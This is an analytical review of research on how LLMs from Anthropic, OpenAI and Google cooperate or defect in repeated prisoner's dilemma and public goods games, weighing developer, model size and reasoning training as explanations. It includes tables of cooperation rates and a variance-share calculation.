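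However, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished at 2%, 49% and 48%, even closer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was. GPT-5.4 Mini finished at 2%, 53% and 45%. Since models from Google and OpenAI had nearly the same figures, the match between the two Claude models is weak evidence of anything particular to Anthropic.

The head-to-head scores may explain why so many models end up near a 49 to 49 split. Their aggressive strategies earn so little that they usually die out. The remaining cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate with each other in nearly every round, so chance decides which of them takes over. We should expect a similar split from any model whose aggressive strategies fail and whose neutral strategies resemble its cooperative ones.

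The two Claude models also reached that result in different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another in 21% of rounds and with cooperative strategies in 15%. Some of them tried cooperating after a long run of mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with one another but cooperated with cooperative strategies in 30% of rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that the new model closely mirrors the old one here, but the old model's aggressive strategies cooperated more with one another than with cooperative strategies, and the new model's did the opposite.

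He compared the four newer models in pairs by the share of runs in which aggression took over in this condition. Three of the six differences were statistically significant, and all three involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose share was 14%. One of these was with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same company. The differences among Claude, GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash were not statistically significant.

### Starting with an aggressive majority

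The results vary more when eight of the 12 players start aggressive. The table gives the percentage of noise-free runs in which aggression took over. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the 2025 paper, because Zúñiga Bolívar did not test those models again.

| Model | Balanced start: Default | Prose | Refine | Aggressive majority: Default | Prose | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
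| GPT-4o | 14 | 13 | 19 | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 46 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 14 | 16 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 23 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 19 | 27 | 36 | 60 | 62 |

With the Default prompt, aggressive takeovers fell from 36% to 12% between the two Claudes, and from 66% to 22% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance variation between runs can't account for either fall. The 95% intervals for the size of the fall are roughly 14 to 34 percentage points for Claude and 34 to 54 for GPT. The two Claudes therefore differ by 24 points here, although they match from a balanced start.

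The 44-point fall at OpenAI is also larger than any gap between two companies' models given the same prompt within either study. With an aggressive majority, the largest such gap is 34 points, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini under the Refine prompt.

Zúñiga Bolívar nevertheless concludes that the gap between companies is larger than any shift within one company's line of models. He supports this with the most extreme results for each company, which come from different conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 77% aggressive takeovers with the Prose prompt, noise and an aggressive majority, while GPT-5.4 Mini had 70% cooperative takeovers with the Refine prompt, no noise and a balanced start. He also compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% aggressive takeovers with the Prose prompt to Claude's 12% with the Default prompt. The 53-point gap shrinks to 33 points if both models get the Prose prompt and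 to 12 if both get the Default prompt. With the Refine prompt, Claude has slightly more aggressive takeovers than Gemini.

The Prose columns are better evidence for a company effect. In them, both Gemini models had more aggressive takeovers than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini, from either starting population. But the pattern holds for only one of the three prompts. With the Default prompt and an aggressive majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash is within two points of GPT-5.4 Mini and 12 points away from the other Gemini model.

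The direction of change between versions also depends on the prompt. With the Refine prompt, takeovers rose from 50% to 59% between the two Claudes, which could be chance. With the Prose prompt, they rose from 35% to 46% between the two GPT models, a difference just large enough to be significant. The reversal was clearer with noise. With the Default prompt and an aggressive majority, takeovers fell from 36% to 12% between the two Claudes without noise, but rose from 41% to 60% with it. Zúñiga Bolívar's own comparison of how the two Claudes perform under noise uses only the balanced start, where the newer model did somewhat better, but not significantly.

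### Harsher strategies that lose more often

It would be natural to read the fall from 66% to 22% as OpenAI's models becoming less aggressive. The scores suggest otherwise.

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies were fairly restrained, cooperating in 26 to 30% of rounds and earning about two points per round. Based on the published scores, in a population with eight aggressive players, aggressive, cooperative and neutral players would each collect about 21.4 points per round from their 11 opponents. No attitude has an advantage at the start, which explains why aggression took over about as often as its starting share would predict.

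GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3% of rounds. Their opponents retaliated, and both sides scored little more than the one point per round that mutual defection gives. In the same population, an aggressive player scored 11.4 points and a cooperative player 17.4, because the few cooperative and neutral players still did well with each other. Aggression loses more often with the newer model because its strategies are harsher.

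Anthropic's models changed in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies always defected against each other, so they did badly in a population made up mostly of aggressive players. In that population, cooperative players started out with 66% more points than aggressive ones, compared with 22% more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The share of takeovers is a poor measure of how aggressive a model is, because it depends on how well the model's aggressive strategies score against its other strategies. A very hostile strategy and a very timid one could both score badly.

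This may also resolve an apparent conflict between two findings. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models tend to produce worse results for the group when their users want them to put individual gain first, whereas Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation usually wins. He suggests that population size or the type of selection might explain the difference, but harsh strategies could produce both results. They score poorly in a mixed population, so the selection process seldom copies them, and when a group consists entirely of exploiters, everyone defects and does badly. In the 2026 study's public goods game, groups of exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible payoff.

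However, we can't tell from that study whether any one company's models got worse, because it compared newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral.

### How far the rerun can be trusted

The two studies differ in which model wrote the code, although Zúñiga Bolívar describes his protocol as identical to the original. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o programmed all the strategies, and Willis and colleagues fixed bugs by hand when the intended behavior was clear. In the rerun, each model programmed its own strategies. Part of the change between versions could therefore come from differences in how closely the code followed the written strategies.

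The OpenAI comparison also mixes the effects of version and size, because GPT-5.4 Mini belongs to a smaller class than GPT-4o. The original figures contain at least one small error, because GPT-4o's three shares for the Default prompt and an aggressive majority add up to 102%.

All 500 runs of a condition use the same 25 strategies per attitude, so the large number of runs reduces the effect of chance on the Moran process but not on what the model happened to write. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this and limits his conclusions to the strategies he collected. He also corrected the first version of his paper, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro's Prose and Refine sets contained 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75 each. With the full Refine set, the most common outcome from a balanced start changed from neutral to cooperative.

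His claim about companies is more careful in the discussion than in the conclusion. In the discussion, he calls the company the strongest observable correlate of the results but says he has not isolated it as a cause, because the effects of a company's training can't be separated from those of its model's coding ability. He also notes that the two Gemini models sometimes differ from each other more than models from different companies do. To separate these influences, he proposes having one model write the code for all the models.

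Rerunning the old models under the new protocol would also help. Zúñiga Bolívar chose not to rerun Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning that adding an experiment to settle one uncertain result would let the results determine the design. This concern is reasonable, but it would not apply to a new study that planned from the start to run both old models in every condition.

### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros had models choose each move and explain it, as in Affonso's experiment. Their games had no fixed length and ended after each round with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, which the prompt stated. A higher probability makes cooperation less worthwhile because the opponent has fewer chances to return it. The prompt also told the model to maximize its total score, so in this experiment, too, the models were playing under an instruction about how to play.

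Most of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed or partly random programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. There were five phases, and after each one the more successful players gained copies at the expense of the others. The researchers ran the 10% and 25% tournaments once with an older pair of models and once with a newer pair, but only the newer pair played the 75% tournament. These are the cooperation rates, in percent:

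| Chance that the game ends after a round | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.9 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 85.2 |
| 25% | 80.2 | 87.1 | 47.3 | 76.8 |
| 75% | not tested | 95.7 | not tested | 2.2 |

The OpenAI model cooperated more than its Google counterpart every time, and OpenAI's rate rose by only about seven points from the older model to the newer one. Both results fit the view that the developer's training sets the disposition. But Google's rate rose by 22 points in the 10% tournaments and by 30 in the 25% tournaments, which narrowed the gap between the companies from 18 points to 2 and from 33 to 10. Knowing that a model came from Google would therefore have been a poor guide to how often it cooperated.

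The 25% tournaments allow a fairer comparison between versions than the 10% tournaments. Over the five phases, the mix of players did not change with the newer models, and with the older ones, one program replaced a single copy of another. In the 10% tournaments, different programs multiplied in the older and newer models' tournaments, so the two groups of models faced increasingly different opponents.

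The fingerprint consists of four probabilities: how often a model cooperates after both players cooperated, after only it cooperated, after only the opponent cooperated, and after both defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros publish fingerprints only for GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model that joined for a single tournament. They call the fingerprints persistent in the sense that each model kept its style from one tournament to another, and they don't show that a successor inherited it.

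Even when the models stay the same, their ranking is more stable than their rates of cooperation. In the 10% tournament, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 15.5% of the time after an opponent had taken advantage of it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3.4% of the time. In another tournament with the same chance of ending, where language models made up 12 of the 20 starting players, the rates were 47.3% for GPT-4o Mini, 9.1% for Gemini and 62.6% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o Mini was more forgiving than Gemini in both tournaments, but its rate was about three times as high in the second.

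The companies' models differed most in the 75% tournament, where Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected and GPT-4o Mini almost always cooperated. Gemini mentioned the likely end of the game in nearly every sampled explanation, which is consistent with adjusting to how long a game will last. GPT-4o Mini made only 194 decisions before it was eliminated. The researchers ran this tournament once, without the older models, so the result doesn't show whether either behavior carried over from an earlier version.

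The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* pointed out that all the models were small or somewhat old, and that more advanced ones might behave differently. Affonso's results support this caution even for small models. In his games too, GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the newer GPT-5 Mini cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash.

### A stable training recipe

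The usual explanation for a company disposition is that the company reuses much of its post-training from one version to the next. It may keep the same methods, the same guidelines for human raters, and some of the same data. Anthropic, for example, combines training on human ratings with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers according to written principles. If those principles favor considerate behavior and stay much the same, successive Claude models might well cooperate to a similar degree.

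Zúñiga Bolívar proposes that the developer's training explains the match between the two Claudes, suggesting that both methods strongly penalize behavior that resembles defection. Willis and colleagues had earlier suggested, more generally, that training models to reflect human values may make them prefer cooperation. Neither paper tests its hypothesis.

In their results, neutral strategies from OpenAI's and Google's models were also cooperative, so the results don't support an explanation specific to Anthropic's training. The cause could be something all three companies do in post-training, or it could be the pretraining data, a possibility Zúñiga Bolívar mentions. Much of the writing on the repeated prisoner's dilemma recommends strategies like tit-for-tat, and Willis and colleagues noticed that both of their models tended to write such strategies. A direct test would compare the same model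 before and after post-training, or train two copies of one model on different principles and have both play the same games.

Some indirect evidence comes from outside games. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, gave 18 models from six companies short passages with blanks to fill in. One blank in each passage offered five options on a scale for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. On the 14 of 18 scales where one end counts as a fault, five companies ranked in a fairly consistent order (Kendall's W = 0.53, where 0 means the rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical). Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest level of the fault on 13 of those 14 scales.

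Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored similarly, despite differing in generation and size. Their scores were within 0.22 points of each other on a five-point scale for each of the four traits with published model scores. Three Meta models differed by 0.51 to 1.19 points on the same traits, largely because of one small model.

A stable training recipe would produce this pattern, but the 14 scales overlap. Five measure some form of sycophancy, and one appears twice with its ends reversed. Bosnjakovic also stresses that the company is not the main source of variation, since models from the same company differed about as much as models from different companies. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also found that models from the same company can differ.

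The consistent order disappeared on scales where neither end is a fault, such as how favorably a model views existing institutions. Companies have an obvious reason to train sycophancy out of their models, but less reason to train them toward a particular position when no answer is correct. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma seems closer to a question with no correct answer. A company could consistently reduce sycophancy and still leave its models' play in these games more or less to chance.

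A developer's training methods can also change. Bosnjakovic found that newer models from four companies were less sycophantic than their predecessors. Deliberate changes in training probably caused this. Affonso also attributes models' strategic personalities to training, but says they shift unpredictably between versions.

Differences between Anthropic's own models also complicate this view. In Affonso's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated much less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models faced different opponents, which may account for part of the gap. If the rest is real, a training recipe shared by the whole Claude family would have to affect a small model quite differently from a larger one.

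## The view that size and reasoning training explain the changes

Claude Haiku 4.5 is Anthropic's small model, and it may cooperate less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 because small models cooperate less whoever makes them. Similarly, GPT-5 Mini may cooperate less than GPT-4.1 Mini because it reasons before it answers. On this view, the release date and the company seem to matter only because they correlate with a model's size and reasoning training.

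Version drift is the change in behavior between versions of a model family under the same test. OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released reasoning models in 2024 and early 2025. On this view, if reasoning lowers cooperation, their models should all have become less cooperative at about the same time.

### Small and large models of one generation

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, an undated forum post, covers more models than any other test of size. More than 100 models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another in about 10,000 games. Within a series, smaller models defected more than larger ones. Defecting did not guarantee a win, and the correlation between defection rate and win rate was below 0.5. GLM-4.5 cooperated a lot and still ranked in the top 15, often by persuading its opponent into a draw.

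The post gives the direction of the effect but not the defection rates or model sizes, so we can't tell how large the effect is. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, which leaves about two games per pair. The comparison also relies on parameter counts (the number of weights in a model), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those secret for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Affonso's figures allow a rough check on these three families, because each sells models in size classes. The small and large models mostly faced different opponents, so conditional cooperation is a better guide than the overall rate. The table gives it in percent, from the smallest model to the largest in each generation:

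| Generation | Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Nano | 35.0 | 5.9 |
| | Mini | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| | Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| | Sonnet | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| | Opus | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| | Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |

Larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic return cooperation more often than smaller ones, which agrees with the forum benchmark. Google's smaller model returns it slightly more often than its larger one. Forgiveness after a defection has no consistent relation to size.

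Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms they pick up in pretraining. Small models might also be worse at using the game's history. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.4% of first rounds, when there was no history to use.

Size alone does not explain the changes between versions. GPT-5 Mini returned cooperation far less often than GPT-4.1 Nano, although the Nano is from a smaller class and an older generation. OpenAI could have made its Minis much smaller between those generations, but outsiders cannot check.

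### Reasoning in single-round games

The evidence on reasoning is stronger, at least for one-round games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game. Each player contributed everything or nothing. The experimenter doubled the contributions and split them equally among the players, so a contributor got back half of its own contribution.

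When GPT-4o decided in one step, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Having it break the problem into five or six steps and work through them before deciding lowered the rate by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Having it reconsider its first decision lowered the rate by a similar amount.

The weights were the same throughout, so a difference in training can't explain the fall. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example Li and Shirado give, the last step is to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That step sets a goal that a player might not otherwise have had, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of thinking longer from the effect of thinking about one's own gain.

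They went on to compare four ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts, using 100 trials per game. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for the ordinary model and the one after it for the reasoning version:

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | Public goods, % contributing | Dictator game, % given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
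| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41.0 → 32.1 |

Every reasoning version cooperated less and gave away less than its non-reasoning counterpart. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation dropped very sharply in OpenAI's and Google's models and only slightly in Anthropic's, while DeepSeek V3 already cooperated very little without reasoning.

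Only the Claude pair is a single model with a setting off and on. The other pairs are separately trained models, so other differences in training could contribute to their gaps. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason, and its weights were the same whether the setting was on or off. It still cooperated in nearly every trial, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model defect.

Defecting always yields a higher payoff in these single-round games, and a model that works through the payoffs carefully should notice this. In a repeated game, careful reasoning can equally favor cooperation, because a partner may return it. A fall in single-round cooperation is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a model will play over ten rounds.

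### Groups that play for many rounds

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. They told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", not that the game would repeat. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740.

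In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. Their behavior also converged over time, as GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more. Groups with two of each model started at 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%. A company that upgrades one agent in a group may therefore see the others behave differently too, even though their weights haven't changed.

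Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game with seven players and 15 rounds. In each round, a player does the following:

1. It joins one of two groups. Members of one can reward or punish each other, and members of the other cannot.
2. It contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.
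3. In the group with sanctions, it can spend from a further 20 tokens. A token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three away.

If all seven players join the same group, each token a player contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that player. Each player ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

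| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less, % | Mean payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |

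The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Both GPT-4o models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. All the models are from OpenAI, so the experiment can't show that reasoning has the same effect at other companies.

The o3-mini results don't fit this pattern neatly, because the model's average contribution rose with reasoning effort. At low and medium effort it mostly contributed a fixed amount. At high effort it contributed at least 15 tokens in 66% of decisions and at most 5 in 30%. Its payoff fell below the 40 tokens that a group with no contributions would earn, probably because it used punishment more heavily. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at high effort and one of o1-preview, compared with five for the other models, so the increase from medium to high effort is uncertain.

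### One model with reasoning on and off

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is the most direct way to isolate the effect of reasoning. Affonso tested two models this way. With reasoning on, cooperation fell by only 0.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither change is statistically significant. Judging by the published standard deviations, reasoning is unlikely to have lowered either rate by much more than five points.

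The setting had no effect on cooperation, but in both pairs the thinking version did better in games that reward planning several steps ahead.

But the effect may be small because Affonso's standard models did much of their reasoning in the visible answer, where they could write thousands of tokens before choosing. In Li and Shirado's comparison, GPT-4o answered in 1.85 seconds on average and o1 in 25.89, so that experiment probably came closer to comparing reasoning with no reasoning.

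DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are separate models, and the two studies had opposite results for them. In single-round games, R1 cooperated less than V3. In Affonso's mostly ten-round games, it cooperated slightly more (36.6% compared with 31.0%), a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. R1 cooperated more in these games because it was more forgiving, cooperating after 22.8% of its opponents' defections, compared with 8.8% for V3. After an opponent cooperated, R1 cooperated slightly less often than V3 (50.7% compared with 54.8%).

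The studies also disagree about models without reasoning training, so they don't establish that reasoning lowers cooperation in single rounds and leaves it unchanged, or even raises it, in repeated games. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemmas but in only 12.8% of first rounds in Affonso's repeated games. Repetition is unlikely to be the cause, because knowing that more rounds will follow should make a player more willing to cooperate at the start. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game but was one of the least cooperative models in Affonso's study, at 19.9%.

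The wording of the prompt or the choice of game probably causes these differences, which are as large as the largest reasoning effects. The effect of reasoning is therefore best judged within one study, and ideally within one model. Extra reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. It made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the prisoner's dilemma, or to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's games. Contributions from o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort.

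### GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano

The steepest falls in Affonso's study may coincide with a switch from non-reasoning to reasoning models. He lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as non-thinking models, but he published settings only for temperature and answer length, not for reasoning effort. If GPT-5's default of medium reasoning effort also applied to Mini and Nano, they played as reasoning models, and comparing them with GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano mixes the effects of a new version with those of added reasoning.

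Even then, reasoning would explain only part of OpenAI's decline. The Mini line lost 44 points, 12 of them between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 Nano, also not a reasoning model, was already as low as 15.1%. Reasoning could account for at most the remaining 32 points in the Mini line and 14 points in the Nano line.

The results for Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash make it doubtful that reasoning training accounts for that much, but those for GPT-4o and o1 make it plausible. Reasoning training may have had a different effect at OpenAI than elsewhere, in which case the company would matter after all. Running GPT-5 Mini at its lowest and highest reasoning effort in the same games would be a cheap way to find out.

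The reasoning explanation only partly fits the later GPT-5 models. If GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 kept GPT-5.1's default of no reasoning, that could help explain why GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.3 would have had the same setting, and it cooperated less than half as often as GPT-5.4.

### Newer models in groups of hundreds

Zúñiga Bolívar cites the finding that newer models do worse for the group when users put their own gain first. The first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, dated February 2026, is the source of this finding. As in the 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues had models write complete strategies. This time each model wrote 512 with a collective attitude and 512 with an exploitative one. Programs based on these strategies then played 20-round games in groups of up to 256.

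The contrast between newer and older models is clearest in a game about a shared resource, such as a fishery. If everyone takes the smaller share, the players use half the stock and it grows back completely, but if everyone takes the larger share, nothing is left after one round.

In this game, groups of strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini did nearly as badly as possible unless most of the strategies were collective. Groups from the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. Since these two are not reasoning models, Willis and colleagues noted that the pattern is consistent with findings that reasoning can impair cooperation.

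Other results in the same version make that reading doubtful. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, and in the public goods game its groups did well even when every strategy was exploitative. Mistral's exploitative and collective strategies were nearly identical. The distance between the two sets, relative to the variation within them, was 0.1 in the public goods game, compared with 1.4 for Claude. Mistral's groups may have avoided disaster because the model failed to follow the instruction to exploit. Mistral and Llama also had trouble turning strategies into working code, and the researchers kept only the strategies that were coded successfully, which probably favored simple ones.

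The current version of the paper no longer makes the claim. It tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini but no older models, so it can't show that newer models are worse.

The two versions offer one example of change within a model family. In a game where at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, GPT-5 Mini's groups of 16 or more did very badly, partly because some strategies followed a rota that the other players could not know about. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups did well in that game once about 45% of the strategies were collective. The instructions changed between the versions, from "exploitative" to "selfish" and similar words, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the model. If the improvement is real, it looks more like better planning than greater willingness to cooperate.

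The current version also models how people might switch between assistants. Each simulated user has a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. After each generation of games, every user looks at one other user at random and may copy that user's choices. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other user's payoff minus the first user's and β sets how strongly this difference affects copying. The probability is 50% when payoffs are equal and rises as the other user's advantage grows. Occasionally, a user's model or attitude changes at random.

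After 2,000 generations, the share of collective users depended heavily on the size of the groups:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% |
| Disaster threshold | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% |

The same three models, with the same strategies available, produced much more selfish populations in large groups. A decline in cooperation among deployed agents could therefore result from more agents interacting, not only from a new model version.

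### Whether the companies' models changed together

In single-round games, the companies' models may all have moved toward defection. Without explicit reasoning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in at least 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas. A year later, the six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all defected in such games, regardless of the models' size or whether they used reasoning.

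The reasoning view predicts this shared shift, although the shift also appeared in models that were not reasoning. Reasoning training might have changed how newer models answer even with reasoning switched off. But the two experiments used different prompts, and Tewolde and colleagues describe their models as instructed to have selfish goals. Some of the 2025 models might also have defected under that instruction.

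Results for Google's models in repeated games contradict the prediction. The Flash line's rise from 8.3% to 56.8%, measured by Affonso, came while Google was adding reasoning to its models. Even with reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 18 points more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Affonso lists both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini as non-thinking models. If that is right about Gemini 3 Flash, a change in reasoning can't explain the last and largest part of the rise in cooperation across Google's models. If Gemini 3 Flash did reason by default, it cooperated about twice as often as its predecessor did with or without reasoning.

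Size doesn't explain the changes any better, as far as anyone outside Google can tell. All three models belong to the Flash class, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperate at almost the same rate. Reasoning may still have lowered cooperation in OpenAI's small models. If it also tends to lower cooperation in Google's models, some other change in Google's training more than offset that effect.

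## How much of the variation belongs to the developer

The developer might explain why cooperation changes between releases if neither size nor reasoning does. The cooperation rates Affonso published for each model are enough to calculate the developer's share of the variation.

### Calculating the developer's share

The developer's share is the proportion of the variation among models that the companies' averages account for:

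developer's share = Σ n_d (m_d − m)² ÷ Σ (x_i − m)²

Here x_i is the cooperation rate of one model, m is the average rate across all models, m_d is the average rate across one developer's models, and n_d is the number of models from that developer. The numerator is the between-developer sum of squares, and the denominator is the total sum of squares. The share is 0% if every developer has the same average, and 100% if each developer's models all cooperate at the same rate but that rate differs between developers.

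Differences between developers account for about 69% of the variation in cooperation rates among the nine frontier models. The models cooperated 55.4% of the time on average. Anthropic's four averaged 70.5%, OpenAI's three 41.7% and Google's two 46.0%. Squaring each developer's distance from the overall average and weighting it by the number of models gives a between-developer sum of 4 × 15.03² + 3 × 13.72² + 2 × 9.47², or about 1,648. The squared distances of the nine individual models from the overall average add up to about 2,400, and 1,648 is 69% of that total.

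Some of the variation between companies would arise by chance, because the averages of a few numbers nearly always differ. With nine companies and one model each, the share would be 100% even if the company made no difference. In general, if the company made no difference, the expected share would be (companies − 1) ÷ (models − 1). For the nine frontier models from three companies, that is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

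The same calculation for Affonso's other models from these three companies gives very different results. The number of models is in brackets:

| Models | Anthropic average, % | OpenAI average, % | Google average, % | Developer's share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 60.2 (6) | 29.6 (8) | 35.3 (6) | 36% | 11% |
| 11 small models, which also played other models | 39.6 (2) | 22.3 (5) | 30.0 (4) | 13% | 20% |
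| 9 frontier models, which played only fixed programs | 70.5 (4) | 41.7 (3) | 46.0 (2) | 69% | 25% |

Among the small models, the company explains 13% of the variation, less than a random grouping would be expected to explain. The 13% is slightly too high because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each count twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Without the duplicates, the share falls to 10%, and a random grouping would be expected to explain 25%.

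Anthropic accounts for nearly all of the developer's seemingly large effect among the frontier models. Between OpenAI's and Google's frontier models, the developer explains only 3% of the variation, and across all 14 models from those two companies it explains 2%. Knowing whether a model comes from OpenAI or Google therefore barely helps predict how often it cooperated in these games.

### Why the figure for all 20 models misleads

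The 36% of variation attributed to the company across all 20 models also reflects which test group each model was in. Four of Anthropic's six entries are frontier models, compared with three of OpenAI's eight and two of Google's six. Frontier models had an average cooperation rate of 55.4%, and small ones 28.3%. If every model had cooperated at its group's average rate, Anthropic would still have come first with 46%, ahead of OpenAI with 38% and Google with 37%. The test group alone accounts for 38% of the variation among the 20 models, slightly more than the company does.

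The test groups also differ in model size and opponents. No model was in both groups, so the averages can't show whether the small models cooperated less because of their size or because they met less cooperative opponents.

Conditional cooperation, the rate at which a model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated, depends less on the opponents and so provides a partial check. By this measure, the developer accounts for 68% of the variation among the frontier models, 21% among the small ones and 38% among all 20. These shares are close to the original figures, so the choice of opponents probably isn't the main reason the developer matters more among the frontier models.

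A better check would be to discard the games between language models and recalculate all 20 rates using only games against the fixed programs. Anyone could do this without new experiments, because the small models also played the fixed programs and Affonso has published the data from every trial.

### What so few models can show

Affonso ran no formal tests of the differences between companies because two to eight models per company are too few. The frontier result supports his caution. The nine cooperation rates can be divided into groups of four, three and two in 1,260 ways, and in 66 of them, or about one in 19, the developer's share of the variation is 69% or more. That is suggestive, but hardly conclusive for a pattern that stands out only after we split the models into two groups.

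One more model could also overturn this result. If Anthropic released a fifth frontier model that cooperated 23% of the time, as GPT-5.3 did, the developer's share of the variation would drop from 69% to 24%, about what chance would produce. That would be a 48-point fall from one version to the next, larger than any in Affonso's data, though OpenAI's frontier models fell by 31 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3.

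A buyer might care less about shares of variation than about whether the old model's cooperation rate is a good guess for the new one's. Affonso's data contain ten steps from one model to the next in the same product line. Guessing that each new model will cooperate as often as its predecessor misses by 18.6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of all the other models in the same test group, regardless of company, is only slightly worse, missing by 19.9 points.

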